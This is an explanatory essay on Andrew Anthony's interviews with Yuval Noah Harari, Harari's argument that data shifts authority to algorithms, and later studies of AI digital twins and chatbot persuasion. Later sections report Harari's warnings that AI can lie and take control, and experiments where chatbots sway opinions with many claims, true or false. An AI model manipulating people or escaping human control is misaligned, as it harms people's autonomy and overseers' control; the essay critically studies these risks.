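# Andrew Anthony's interviews with Yuval Noah Harari on data, algorithms and AI

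## The interviews and how Anthony presented Harari

Yuval Noah Harari (born 1976) is an Israeli historian who writes popular books about the human past and future. He argues that computers with enough personal data will understand people better than people understand themselves, and that whoever controls the data will then hold power over everyone else. The journalist Andrew Anthony interviewed him in 2017 and 2018, for a British newspaper and a New Zealand magazine. This was before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Harari's warnings at the time were largely about big data, meaning very large collections of records about people that computers process to find patterns and make predictions.

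Harari began as a specialist in medieval and early modern warfare, with an Oxford doctorate on Renaissance military memoirs. At the Hebrew University of Jerusalem he taught an introductory course on world history, and his lecture notes grew into *Sapiens* (in Hebrew in 2011, in English in 2014). In it he argues that humans came to dominate the planet because shared fictions, such as religions and money, let them cooperate in huge numbers. In *Homo Deus* (2016 in English) he imagined people merging with machines and handing decisions to algorithms, which are methodical sets of steps for calculating, solving problems or reaching decisions. *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) is about the present. In *Yuval Noah Harari on The Story of Sapiens*, the podcaster Tim Ferriss said the three books had sold about 27.5 million copies by October 2020. An earlier English version of *Sapiens* that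 Harari self-published on Amazon had sold about 2,000.

Anthony has written for the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, since 1993. His publisher, Penguin, lists his subjects on its page *Andrew Anthony* as politics, crime, sport, literature, television and popular culture, so he came to Harari as a general feature writer. He also writes from Britain for the New Zealand Listener, a weekly magazine.

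His three pieces on Harari are:

- "Homo sapiens as we know them will disappear in a century or so", an interview in the Observer of 19 March 2017, the year after *Homo Deus* came out in English.
- "The idea of free information is extremely dangerous", an interview in the Observer of 5 August 2018, the month in which *21 Lessons* came out in Britain.
- A profile in the Listener's issue of 8 September 2018, also about *21 Lessons*, from a telephone call during a trip that Harari made to the United States. In print it is Anthony's *Sounding The Alarm* (2018); the online version of 22 September is Anthony's *Humanity is on 'the highway to digital dictatorship', says Yuval Noah Harari* (2018).

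This account rests mainly on the Listener profile, because the texts of the Observer interviews were not available to consult.

### The Listener profile

Anthony opens with a party game in which you ask your cleverest friend who wrote *Renaissance Military Memoirs* and get a blank look. The answer is Harari, who by his own account had an audience of about five people only a few years earlier. Much of the article describes his rise since then, and Anthony plainly enjoys the writing that brought it about. He reports that Harari talks as he writes, in "perfectly weighted sentences, gleaming with clear-eyed logic".

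Anthony then narrows the new book to one of its subjects, though *21 Lessons* also has chapters on work, war, terrorism, religion, immigration and other topics. He says Harari's main concern is the merging of information technology with biotechnology, not nuclear proliferation or climate change, though Harari grants that these are important. This oversimplifies Harari's view. In the same season, he told PJ Grisar of the Forward, a Jewish news organisation in the United States, that humanity's three biggest problems were nuclear war, climate change and technological disruption (*7 Questions For Yuval Noah Harari*). Still, the narrower focus makes Anthony's article clearer by centring it on Harari's argument that authority will move from people to algorithms once machines can read human feelings.

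Anthony worries a little that the books are so clear that a reader can easily get the impression of being in the company of "a great seer". He asks whether it troubles Harari that readers may expect him to have an answer to everything. Harari says it does, especially as he lacks most of the answers, and that he knows the human wish to find somebody who has them all and do what that person says. It is a good question and a disarming reply, but Harari disclaims only knowledge of what to do. He stands by his diagnosis, and later in the same article he tells Anthony that "we are very close to the point" at which some outside system will read people's feelings more accurately than they can themselves. If readers are taking anything on trust here, it is this forecast, which is the kind of claim a seer makes, and Anthony's question doesn't address it.

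Anthony does have a defence on this point. He writes that Harari puts almost every question in moderating language and keeps acknowledging the role of assumption and educated guesswork. The sentence he quotes from the book only half supports this. In it, Harari predicts that the merger of the two technologies "will produce" algorithms that understand his feelings much better than he does, and that authority will then "probably" shift to computers. He hedges the second prediction but not the first, on which it depends. The New Zealand writer Danyl Mclauchlan (2018) noticed this habit in the same month in *Book of the Week*, a review for the website the Spinoff. He called Harari the most lucid communicator of challenging ideas since Bertrand Russell, but thought his detached voice made highly speculative theories sound like established facts.

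The little evidence in the profile comes from Anthony himself. He brings up the recent scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He writes that the affair showed it was already possible to target people's feelings or prejudices and nudge them in a chosen direction with selected news, real or fake. He presents this as something everybody has seen, then reports Harari's prediction that the practice will spread and grow subtler. Harari used the case in much the same way elsewhere, telling Grisar it was a very small foretaste. But Anthony does not distinguish between collecting data and aiming messages at people and actually changing their minds.

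Anthony's second illustration is better. He imagines a government that makes its citizens hand over extensive medical data or risk losing social benefits and health coverage. The government could use the data to improve the nation's health greatly, or to discriminate against people with unlucky genes. In either case, Anthony observes, individual rights as liberals have traditionally understood them would hardly matter. Harari usually makes the same two-sided point with sensors on the body. He spoke to Grisar of a Fitbit that reports your blood pressure to Amazon every hour, which could lead to the best health care in history or to "creepy digital dictatorships". Anthony's version is more believable because it requires only a database and a state willing to use compulsion, with no new technology. But for the same reason it doesn't support the claim about feelings, since a government can penalise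 people for their genes without understanding them at all.

Anthony is also sympathetic about the book's politics. Harari tells him of a "big dilemma". He thought the liberal order, meaning one that treats the individual's own feelings and choices as the highest authority, was not up to the problems of the century, but he feared that criticising it would help religious fanatics and nationalists who want to destroy it. Anthony says such a book has to be written very carefully, and he finds Harari's sympathies clearly progressive. Dominic Sandbrook was less patient. *Get with the Programme*, his review for the Literary Review, treats the dilemma as comic and finds the political observations so bland that no autocrat could draw comfort from them. The dilemma did turn out to have some substance. In 2019 the Russian edition of *21 Lessons* appeared without several passages critical of Vladimir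 Putin, a change Harari had authorised. He explained that Russian censorship would otherwise have blocked the book, and that he preferred its ideas to reach Russian readers.

Near the end, Anthony reports the second of his two questions to Harari, asking what hope there is if politicians know too little about technology to govern it and humans fall so easily for lies. "None of this is inevitable," answers Harari, whom Anthony describes as "suddenly eager to sound a note of optimism". He says states could agree not to produce autonomous weapons, governments could pass laws on the ownership and use of data, and individuals could ask what control they have over the data on their own phones. Anthony adds that the most vital thing may be to get informed, and that Harari is "not a bad place to start".

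The headline and standfirst present Harari as a prophet, a role he declines in this ending. He told Anthony that centralised data-processing systems are "the highway to digital dictatorship", his term for rule by whoever controls centralised data about a population. That is a warning about a kind of system and a reason to regulate it. But in the online headline humanity is already on the highway, and in the print standfirst "we merrily travel" it. Editors usually write such lines, so Anthony may have had no say in them.

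### What Anthony left out

Anthony quotes nobody except Harari. He names no scientist, philosopher or political theorist who disagrees with Harari, and he never asks what it would mean for a machine to understand a feeling better than the person who has it. It could mean predicting what the person will choose, or naming an emotion that the person denies, and a system might do one but not the other. Anthony also doesn't ask who decides which is right when the person and the machine disagree. The profile contains the claim in two forms, one from the book and one from the telephone call, but nothing that would help a reader judge it.

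Steve Paulson, a public-radio producer, interviewed Harari about the same book for the science magazine Nautilus in *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls* (2018). When Harari told him that science had shown free will to be a myth, Paulson replied that many scientists and philosophers were unwilling to give up the idea. This objection led Harari to argue that nature contains only deterministic and random processes, neither of which amounts to freedom. Readers of the Nautilus interview can judge that argument for themselves. The Listener gives them only Anthony's summary of Harari's view, that the liberal conception of free will "is fast becoming out of date", without the reasoning behind it.

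Anthony also doesn't remark on how odd it is that Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, admired Harari, who was warning the public about companies that gather data on everyone. He lists Zuckerberg and Bill Gates among Harari's admirers as a measure of success. Two months later, the New York Times published a profile of Harari about technology executives' love for a man who predicts doom from their products. John Battelle, a writer on the industry, took up the subject in Battelle Media's *When Tech Loves Its Fiercest Critics, Buyer Beware* (2018) and called Harari "tech's favorite self-flagellant". The attraction could have several explanations, some of them flattering to the executives.

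Anthony also makes a small factual error when he says that Harari and his husband live on a moshav, an agricultural cooperative. Harari told Ferriss in 2020 that this was "just not true". He said they lived in a middle-class suburb of Tel Aviv and that he had tried many times to get the error removed from Wikipedia. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, but Anthony could have avoided it by asking Harari over the phone.

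### The profile beside the reviews

There is a decent case for Anthony's approach. In a short magazine article, he clearly introduced Harari, three bestsellers and a difficult argument to readers who might know none of them. He told them that Harari was not an infallible guide. He also judged correctly what sort of book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* was. The Publishers Weekly review (2018) had already described it as exploratory, meant to provoke debate without offering definitive solutions, and Harari closes the profile by telling Anthony that "you can't have answers before you have a debate".

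By the date of the Listener's issue, the book already had critics who could have supplied an opposing view. Gavin Jacobson, reviewing it in the New Statesman of 22 August, found its lessons too vague or too hollow to guide anyone, and quoted lines such as "Humans have bodies" and "change itself is the only certainty". Anthony had found Harari's logic clear-eyed, but Jacobson thought he sounded like an undergraduate struggling to reach the word count. Anthony also admired Harari's caution, which Jacobson considered second-rate essay writing because Harari first says that war is not inevitable and then that it would be naive to think it impossible. Jacobson's larger complaint was political. He objected that Harari described problems on the scale of the species but recommended self-knowledge, with no thoughts on collective action.

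Here the profile helps Harari, perhaps by accident. Two of the three remedies he offers Anthony, the weapons agreement and the data laws, are collective. Anthony mentions meditation only to say that Harari does it for two hours a day, although the book ends with a chapter on the subject. His readers therefore saw a more political Harari than Jacobson did. Grisar did ask whether meditation might be a way to fight the algorithms. Harari said that it was no silver bullet, but that knowing yourself had become urgent now that companies and governments were competing to know you first.

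Other reviewers disagreed widely. Kirkus Reviews called the book "yet another tour de force", while Sandbrook called it "almost completely worthless". James Snell, in The National's *Is '21 Lessons for the 21st Century' another hit*, found Harari's prognosis portentous but not truly substantive. John Fanning, in Dublin Review of Books' *The Future's Bovine* (2018), found the book's lack of coherence infuriating at times but still considered it an important contribution.

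Fintan O'Toole's Irish Times review of *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* is the most useful comparison with the profile, because O'Toole liked the book for many of Anthony's reasons and still argued with it. He too noticed that Harari had become "a kind of universal guru", and he thought Harari's professed bewilderment guarded against the pomposity that goes with the position. He praised Harari's "dazzling clarity" but objected that the history was too schematic. Harari describes the twentieth century as a choice between fascism, communism and liberalism. O'Toole answered that liberalism was never one story, since the welfare state and the worship of markets rest on quite different ones. His objection takes only three or four sentences, and Anthony could have included something like it in an admiring profile.

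Anthony's gentleness was nevertheless typical of interviews with Harari at the time. Simon Worrall (2018), in *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?*, introduced Harari to National Geographic's readers as one of the world's most exciting young thinkers, and the summary above his interview warned of trouble ahead before adding "But there's hope". Grisar's questions for the Forward were hardly tougher than Anthony's, though he did ask whether Harari had been nervous about telling readers in Israel how small a part Jewish history plays in the human story. He also printed his questions in full, so readers can see what he did and did not ask. In a follow-up article, The Forward's *Yuval Noah Harari Thinks We Should Challenge Liberal Myths*, he noted the irony that a writer who denies that individuals think freely had himself become a celebrated individual, a "guru" and "prophet"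 whose fans were keeping the myth alive. Anthony's "great seer" passage comes close to the same point.

Even the hostile reviewers mostly did not challenge Harari's central premise that machines will soon understand our feelings better than we do. Jacobson and Sandbrook accused him of saying what everyone knew, but that criticism hardly fits this claim, and neither of them discussed it. Mclauchlan came closest to challenging it, with a remark about speculation that sounds like fact. The neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan attacked the science more fully in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022), where she called him a "science populist".

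## Harari's argument that data moves authority from people to algorithms

The claim that machines will soon understand our feelings better than we do is one step in a longer argument. Harari made it in much the same words in *Homo Deus*, in *21 Lessons*, and in his talks about them. At its strongest, it runs:

1. Liberal politics and markets rest on the belief that nobody outside you can really understand your feelings.
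2. Biology and computing together now allow an outside system to gather and process enough data to understand them better than you do.
3. A system that understands you better than you do can predict your choices and steer them.
4. People hand such a system their decisions, and authority passes to it.

### From feelings to data

In Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), the transcript of a talk, Harari says that Europeans in the Middle Ages looked to God to learn who should rule and how to live, and asked a priest or a rabbi if they had no direct connection to God. Over the last two or three centuries, he says, humanism moved this authority from God to human feelings. We now learn who should rule by asking every voter, and whether a car is good by seeing if customers like it. If two men are in love and harm nobody, a humanist sees nothing wrong, whatever the Bible says. Harari told Anthony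 that liberals can treat feelings as the final authority because they assume that you have "privileged access" to your own inner world.

This argument mixes history with philosophy. Modern states do hold elections, but Harari is interpreting when he says they hold them because voters know their own minds best. People could want a vote simply because they have to live under the result.

Harari thinks liberals were always wrong about free will, for the reason he gave Paulson. To show that randomness is not freedom, he asked Google's staff, in an episode of the podcast Talks at Google (2018), to imagine a robot whose decisions depend on the decay of uranium atoms. Nobody could predict what it would do, but it would not be free. Yet in *A Future Without Free Will*, a set of extracts from *21 Lessons*, he grants that trusting your feelings used to be good advice. Even if the Spanish Inquisition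 or the KGB had watched you every minute, they lacked the biology and the computers to work out what shaped your desires. On this account free will has always been a myth, and the only change is that somebody may soon be able to exploit that. So Harari's argument depends less on denying free will than he suggests. It requires only that your choices have causes an outsider can learn about, which plenty of people who believe in free will would grant.

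Harari has a formula for how secret feelings become readable: B × C × D = AHH. B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power and D for data, while AHH is the ability to hack humans, meaning to understand and manipulate what goes on inside them. The formula can't be used for actual calculations, but multiplication is the right operation because the product is zero if any factor is zero. The KGB, for example, could collect data all day and still be unable to hack people because it lacked the other factors.

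Harari told Google's staff that most of the data companies held in 2018 came from outside the body, such as what you search for and buy, where you go and whom you meet. He expected the real change to come when sensors measured the body itself, or when cameras could detect your blood pressure from your face and your mood from tiny movements of your eyes and mouth. Whether they can do this is an empirical question, and his estimates of when it would happen varied. He told Anthony that we were very close, but told Google's staff that it might take five, ten or twenty years.

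The claim "better than you" is also partly philosophical, because no sensor can settle who is right when the person and the machine disagree, a question Anthony left out.

Influencing people takes much less than knowing them better than they know themselves, as Harari's own examples show. He imagines algorithms that watch what you do online and advise Coca-Cola to sell you its drink with a shirtless man rather than a shirtless woman. Coca-Cola would only have to know which picture works on you. He also suggested to his Carnegie Council audience, strictly as a hypothesis, that Facebook could decide an American election if it knew which 100,000 people in Pennsylvania were undecided and what to tell each of them. Facebook would only have to persuade some of them and could be wrong about the rest. This part of the argument could therefore survive even if machines never know us that well. It does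 depend on such messages changing minds, which is a separate empirical question.

Harari's account of how people come to give up their decisions starts with Amazon's book recommendations, which are based on what you and millions of others liked before. Amazon's Kindle e-reader also records which pages you read fast and where you stopped. With face recognition, Amazon could detect where you laughed. With sensors on the body, which in 2017 he thought would probably be possible in five to ten years, it could record how every sentence of *War and Peace* affected your blood pressure. It could then advise you on what to study, whom to date and whom to vote for. He says Amazon would only have to be better than the average human, not perfect, and people make terrible mistakes about marriages and careers.

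Harari cites Google Maps as evidence that people will go along with this. In his example, you ignore the app's directions, follow your gut into a traffic jam, and next time follow the app. This is good evidence that people defer to a system that serves them well. But the app has no data about your feelings, and you still choose where to go. People can evidently hand over some decisions without anybody reading their feelings. Harari cares most about a different case, in which the system also picks the destination.

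Harari also describes a more worrying possibility, that algorithms could become better than people at making decisions because people get worse at it. If companies and governments bombard people with well-targeted propaganda, people's own feelings become less reliable, until people have to trust the algorithms as a pilot with vertigo has to trust the instruments.

"Authority" also has two senses here. Whether people will obey algorithms is an empirical question, but whether they should is a philosophical one that the algorithms' practical success can't settle. Dataism is Harari's name for the worldview that people should obey algorithms. It places authority in data, as humanism placed it in feelings. A Dataist sees the universe as a flow of data and organisms as little more than biochemical algorithms, and thinks humanity's purpose is to build an all-encompassing data-processing system and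 then merge into it. Harari describes Dataism as a coming rival to liberalism and wants people to examine it critically.

### A job offer

Suppose a nurse, Leila, has two job offers, one on a ward in her home town and a better-paid one at a clinic abroad. Her parents and friends have opinions, but everybody agrees that the decision is hers, because only she knows how she feels about leaving. She feels excited about the clinic.

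The assistant on Leila's phone has ten years of her messages, sleep and heart rate data from her watch, and the records of thousands of nurses who moved abroad. She slept badly for months after her last move, and the assistant predicts that she will leave the clinic within a year. This forecast may well be better than her own, though much of it is based on the other nurses' records and not on any insight into Leila.

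The company behind the assistant can also use the assistant's information about her. If the clinic pays, the assistant can repeat the offer on the evening after a bad shift, when she is most likely to accept. To do this, it only has to detect that she had a bad shift.

Suppose instead that the advice is honest, Leila stays at home, and she is content. Next year she asks the assistant which flat to rent, and later whether to marry her boyfriend. Nobody has forced her, and no law gives the assistant power over her. But she has less reason to trust it than a driver has to trust a map, because a driver who ignores the map soon gets stuck in traffic and learns that it was right, while Leila will never find out how she would have liked the clinic. People may come to rely on such advice about careers and marriages long before anybody has shown that it is reliable.

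### Organisms as algorithms, and three futures

*Homo Deus* offers a deeper reason to think that a machine could do all this. McCay (2018), in *The Value of Consciousness and Free Will in a Technological Dystopia*, sets out the premises. According to Harari, biologists have concluded that humans are algorithms too. A coffee vending machine goes through its steps by means of gears and circuits, and a human does so by means of sensations, emotions and thoughts. He then argues:

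- Organisms are algorithms, which natural selection has shaped over millions of years.
- The material of the calculator makes no difference to the calculation. Two beads plus two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic.
- So there is no reason to think that organisms can do things that non-organic algorithms will never match or surpass.

Harari doesn't expect the machines to be conscious. He thinks intelligence is becoming separate from consciousness, and that the computers of 2016 were no more conscious than those of the 1950s.

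Harari's conclusion is about what is possible in principle, and he gives no date for it. His premises are also stronger than the argument about data requires. An insurer can forecast how many of us will crash our cars without believing that drivers are algorithms, and a system could forecast Leila's resignation without assuming that she is one. But Harari writes that if organisms work in an inherently different way from algorithms, computers will not be able to understand us and direct our lives. He closes the book with questions that include whether organisms really are just algorithms. McCay, a legal scholar in Sydney, takes seriously the possibility that they are not.

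Harari draws three futures from these premises, which can overlap. In one, most people lose their economic value because machines can do their work, even without understanding feelings. He told the Carnegie Council that this had already happened in armies, which used to need millions of common soldiers and now rely on small professional forces and on machines such as drones. If drivers, cashiers and family doctors go the same way, they will form a "useless class", and governments will lose an old reason to pay for schools and hospitals. Even Hitler and Stalin paid for these, he says, because they needed soldiers and workers. New jobs may appear, but a 50-year-old cashier will struggle to become a software engineer, and computers may do the new jobs better too. Harari worried more about textile workers in Bangladesh than about Swedes, whose government would probably tax the big companies and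 support them.

In another future, people may still have some economic use, but algorithms manage their lives, including their choice of partner. Harari's argument about data leads to this future, and Leila is heading towards it.

The remaining possibility is an enhanced elite. Kings only imagined they were more capable than peasants, but the rich could use bioengineering and brain-computer links to make themselves more capable than the poor. Harari thinks this gap would be almost impossible to close. It depends on medicine and money, and could come about even if he were wrong about data and feelings.

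In 2017, a member of the Carnegie Council audience asked Harari who would control the algorithms. He answered that humans very likely would in the short term. In the longer term, he said, the algorithms might become too sophisticated for anybody to understand, and even the elite would then lose authority to them. This danger now takes up most of his interviews.

### From data to agents

In 2018 Harari kept AI in the background. The danger in Anthony's profile comes from people who control the data, whether in an unscrupulous corporation or an authoritarian government. On the same American tour, Harari told Google's staff that everybody wanted to talk to him about AI, but that the really important thing was the biotech and AI by itself "won't really go very far". AI has advanced a great deal since then, largely through chatbots trained on text rather than biometric data.

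By 2024, when he published *Nexus*, a history of information networks, Harari had shifted his emphasis to AI as an agent. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview for Noema magazine, he told Gardels that AI is not a tool, because people decide what to print on a press and which city to bomb, but an AI can make such decisions itself. His first example was social media. Companies set their algorithms to keep people on the site for longer, and the algorithms did so by spreading hatred and fear, which no manager had asked for. This is a fairly modest kind of agency, since people chose the goal and the software found the means.

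Harari expected AI to gain power inside bureaucracies rather than through a robot uprising. He compared it to a lawyer who knows only corporate tax, and who would be helpless on the savannah but is very powerful inside the American legal system. "AI bureaucrats" in banks, companies and universities would decide who gets a loan, a job or a place. He had also used the loan example in 2017 to show that a bank may obey an algorithm it cannot explain because the algorithm tends to be right.

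The loan example is a simpler argument than the one about feelings. A bank's AI has authority over you because the bank gave it that authority, whether or not you trust it or it understands you. Harari's argument now requires only that institutions let machines decide, so it no longer depends on sensors, privileged access or people gradually coming to trust the algorithm.

In 2026 Harari has emphasised AI's agency in almost everything he says on the subject. At Davos in January, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he called AI a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He added that it can invent new kinds of knives and can lie. He asked the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and go to court. Corporations already have this status, but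 humans make their decisions. An AI could soon run a company with no human executives.

He used the example of the knife again in July, in *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview with Jiménez Barca (2026) for El País, along with that of nuclear energy, which does not decide whether to destroy a city or light it. A drone with AI could choose which building to hit, he said, and an AI weapon could invent a previously unknown weapon. As evidence that machines invent things, he cited AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 with a new way of playing.

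His timetable has also shortened. In 2024 he compared ChatGPT to an amoeba and told Gardels to expect the AI equivalent of a Tyrannosaurus in 2040 or 2050. InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he told The Economist that, on current trends, AI would quite probably surpass humans within ten years and take control.

On stage in London on 5 October, Harari gave a reason for expecting control to follow from intelligence. He says in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) that there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans. This may be true between species, but it is less obvious within one. Harari had pointed out to Gardels that nuclear physicists usually take their orders from experts in ideology or theology, who know far less about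 bombs. He would presumably reply that the gap between AI and humans will be much wider, since he expects it to be at least as big as the one between humans and chickens.

Harari does not want to stop AI. When his fellow speaker, the journalist Maria Ressa, asked whether development should stop or pause, he answered that they were not advocating that, because AI could do a lot of good in medicine, transport and schools. He said people should use existing AIs for such purposes and not race to superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. He called the race "ideological, almost religious". A year earlier he had signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of AI, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the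 public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) includes his comment as a signatory, which describes superintelligence as "completely unnecessary" and recommends "controllable AI tools" instead.

Harari's use of the word "tools" is surprising, because he insists that AI is not a tool. He had even told Gardels that if you can anticipate everything a system will do, it is not AI. The two positions are consistent only if agency comes in degrees, so that a program that reads scans for a doctor makes few decisions and a superintelligence would make nearly all of them. That view is reasonable, but less dramatic than his knife comparison.

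Harari has always said that none of this is inevitable, but his original reason no longer fully applies. In 2017 he showed the Carnegie Council a photograph of Korea at night, with the South brightly lit and the North dark. Both countries had electricity but had chosen to use it differently. This reasoning works for tools, but if an AI makes its own choices, ours matter mostly before we build it or put it in charge. Harari now talks in these terms too. He said in London that humans are still in control but could lose that control very soon if they decide badly. In the August interview he also objected that the people who call this loss of control inevitable are often the heads of AI companies, and that the claim relieves them of responsibility for it.

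## Can machines know, steer and replace human judgement?

Harari's forecast depends on machines that can read people, influence them and make decisions in their place. When Anthony interviewed him, hardly anyone had tested these abilities directly. Researchers have since tested them many times, mostly in large language models, the text-trained AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Reading feelings and predicting answers

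In Current Affairs, Darshana Narayanan criticises a thought experiment Harari used during the pandemic. He imagined a government that made every citizen wear a bracelet to monitor temperature and heart rate, and said such data could reveal what makes you laugh, cry or get angry. Narayanan answers that nobody can infer an emotion from bodily measurements without knowing the context, since your heart beats harder when you meet an old enemy, meet a new lover or drink coffee. She says extra sensors and cameras don't solve the problem, because people and cultures differ in how they express and interpret feelings.

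This is a good objection to the bracelet but a weaker one to Harari's larger argument, because the companies he worries about have plenty of context. A phone that records your pulse may also hold your calendar, your location and the receipt from the coffee shop. Narayanan gives less reason to doubt that a machine could read the body when it has this information too.

Researchers have meanwhile made progress without sensors by building "digital twins", language models that receive a lot of information about one person and then answer questions as that person would. A twin can't be expected to score 100%, because people change some of their answers when asked the same questions twice, so the natural baseline is how consistently people repeat their own answers.

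*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) summarises two of the main results. Park and colleagues (2024) built twins from interviews and surveys, then tested them on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, without showing them the answers. The twins matched people's answers 86% as well as people matched their own when asked again. If you repeated 80% of your answers, your twin would get about 69% right. In the second result, basic twins built from Twin-2K-500, a data set with more than 500 answers from each person, were 71.7% accurate. That was about 87.7% of the human baseline, which implies that people's consistency was roughly 82% on the same measure.

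Twins of online survey workers did less well. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), the twins answered only when they were more than 75% confident, which left about half the questions to the humans. The twins' 1,933 answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, about the difference between "agree" and "somewhat agree".

These results are impressive, but they don't show that a machine can know you better than you know yourself. The tests count the person's own answer as correct, so they can show that a machine predicts your answers well, but not that it is right about you when you are wrong. To test that, researchers would have to compare the person's forecast and the machine's with what happened later. For example, they could ask both Leila, the nurse with two job offers, and her assistant whether she would still be at the clinic in a year, then check a year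 later. The twins also learned about people largely from what those people said about themselves, so they depend on the privileged access that Harari expects machines to make obsolete.

The Twin-2K-500 twins also reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that the researchers tested. This weakness matters for manipulation because somebody who wants to steer you has to know how your response will change when the message or the situation changes. A twin can be good at guessing your opinions without being good at predicting those changes.

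Narayanan worries most that people will believe in such machines too early. If we accept that surveillance technology knows us better than we do, she writes, we risk "letting the algorithms gaslight us", and letting them decide who is employable or who is a security risk. She noted in 2022 that companies had already used algorithms to screen millions of job applicants, with no peer-reviewed evidence that the algorithms could predict job performance. The digital twins make this worry more pressing, because a system that is usually right about you is easy to trust when it is wrong.

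### Does personal data help to persuade?

Anthony's example of steering was Cambridge Analytica. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, investigated the company for three years and went through 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. ICO (2020), its final letter to Parliament on the case, reports that the company had bought, by one estimate, over 130 billion data points, mostly about American voters, and combined them with the Facebook data. But it built its models mainly with off-the-shelf tools, and its own staff were worried about some of its leaders' public claims about its influence. It took no part in Britain's referendum on the European Union beyond some early enquiries. The researcher Jennifer Cobbe (2020) called its techniques "commonplace" and thought the company had become a distraction from Facebook's own power.

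The regulator's findings undermine the company's boasts, which were one of the main reasons for believing that the advertisements had a large effect. They don't prove that the advertisements had no effect, because the regulator was enforcing data law and didn't measure how many votes changed.

Experiments with chatbots provide much better evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, for about nine minutes on average. The model argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group who had no such conversation. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points.

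In some of the conversations, the model also had personal data. The simplest version gave it the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. More complex versions used training data that also covered age, gender, party and similar details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any of the studies. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points. A chatbot without personal data can still respond to whatever you type, so these figures measure only the effect of the extra information.

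For a while, one well-known experiment seemed to show a much bigger benefit. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either a human or GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human of moving people towards its side. The article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that last claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate still favours personalisation, by 49%, but the experiment was too small to settle the matter, with a margin of error running from slightly below zero to 128%.

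Other studies also found little or mixed benefit from personalising messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested messages about immigration and schools on about 3,700 Americans. Messages written for the individual were not clearly better than a generic one, although the experiments could have detected a difference of two points. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both studies, so using inaccurate data about people may be worse than using none.

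Chatbots can produce a great many arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set them against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped to choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, whether or not the claims were true, and people were largely unable to tell the true ones from the false. This is worrying, but it is closer to overwhelming people with claims than to hacking them.

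Most of the AI's effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had all been paid to take part, and a campaign would find it harder to get voters to argue with a chatbot for a quarter of an hour.

Harari could reasonably reply that somebody's age and politics are very thin data compared with what he has in mind, since he expected the real change to come from sensors on the body. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested something like this with virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each of 24 people had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state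 and adapt to it. Before people knew about this, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole experiment, people moved towards its position in 53% of the conversations with measurements and 26% of those without.

If this result holds up, it is the best evidence yet for Harari's prediction about sensors. But the sample was tiny, and the chatbot without measurements didn't get the instructions either, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the measurements from that of the instructions. The chatbot with measurements also asked fewer questions and made more statements, which may be why it was persuasive. The researchers didn't test whether it had read anyone's emotions correctly. Even if Narayanan is right that the body can't be read in this way, the readings could still help a machine persuade people.

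Most of these experiments are also limited because they measured opinions rather than actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. So the finding that personal data adds little to an argument may not apply to getting people to act.

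*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) contains a hint of this, from an experiment before Poland's presidential election. Chatbots that argued for a candidate changed how people said they would vote, about equally with and without personalisation. But among supporters of one candidate, Rafał Trzaskowski, the personalised chatbot also raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, a gain that disappeared without personalisation. Supporters of his opponent showed no such gain, so the result could be due to chance. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and real voters may react differently (Nature Asia, 2025).

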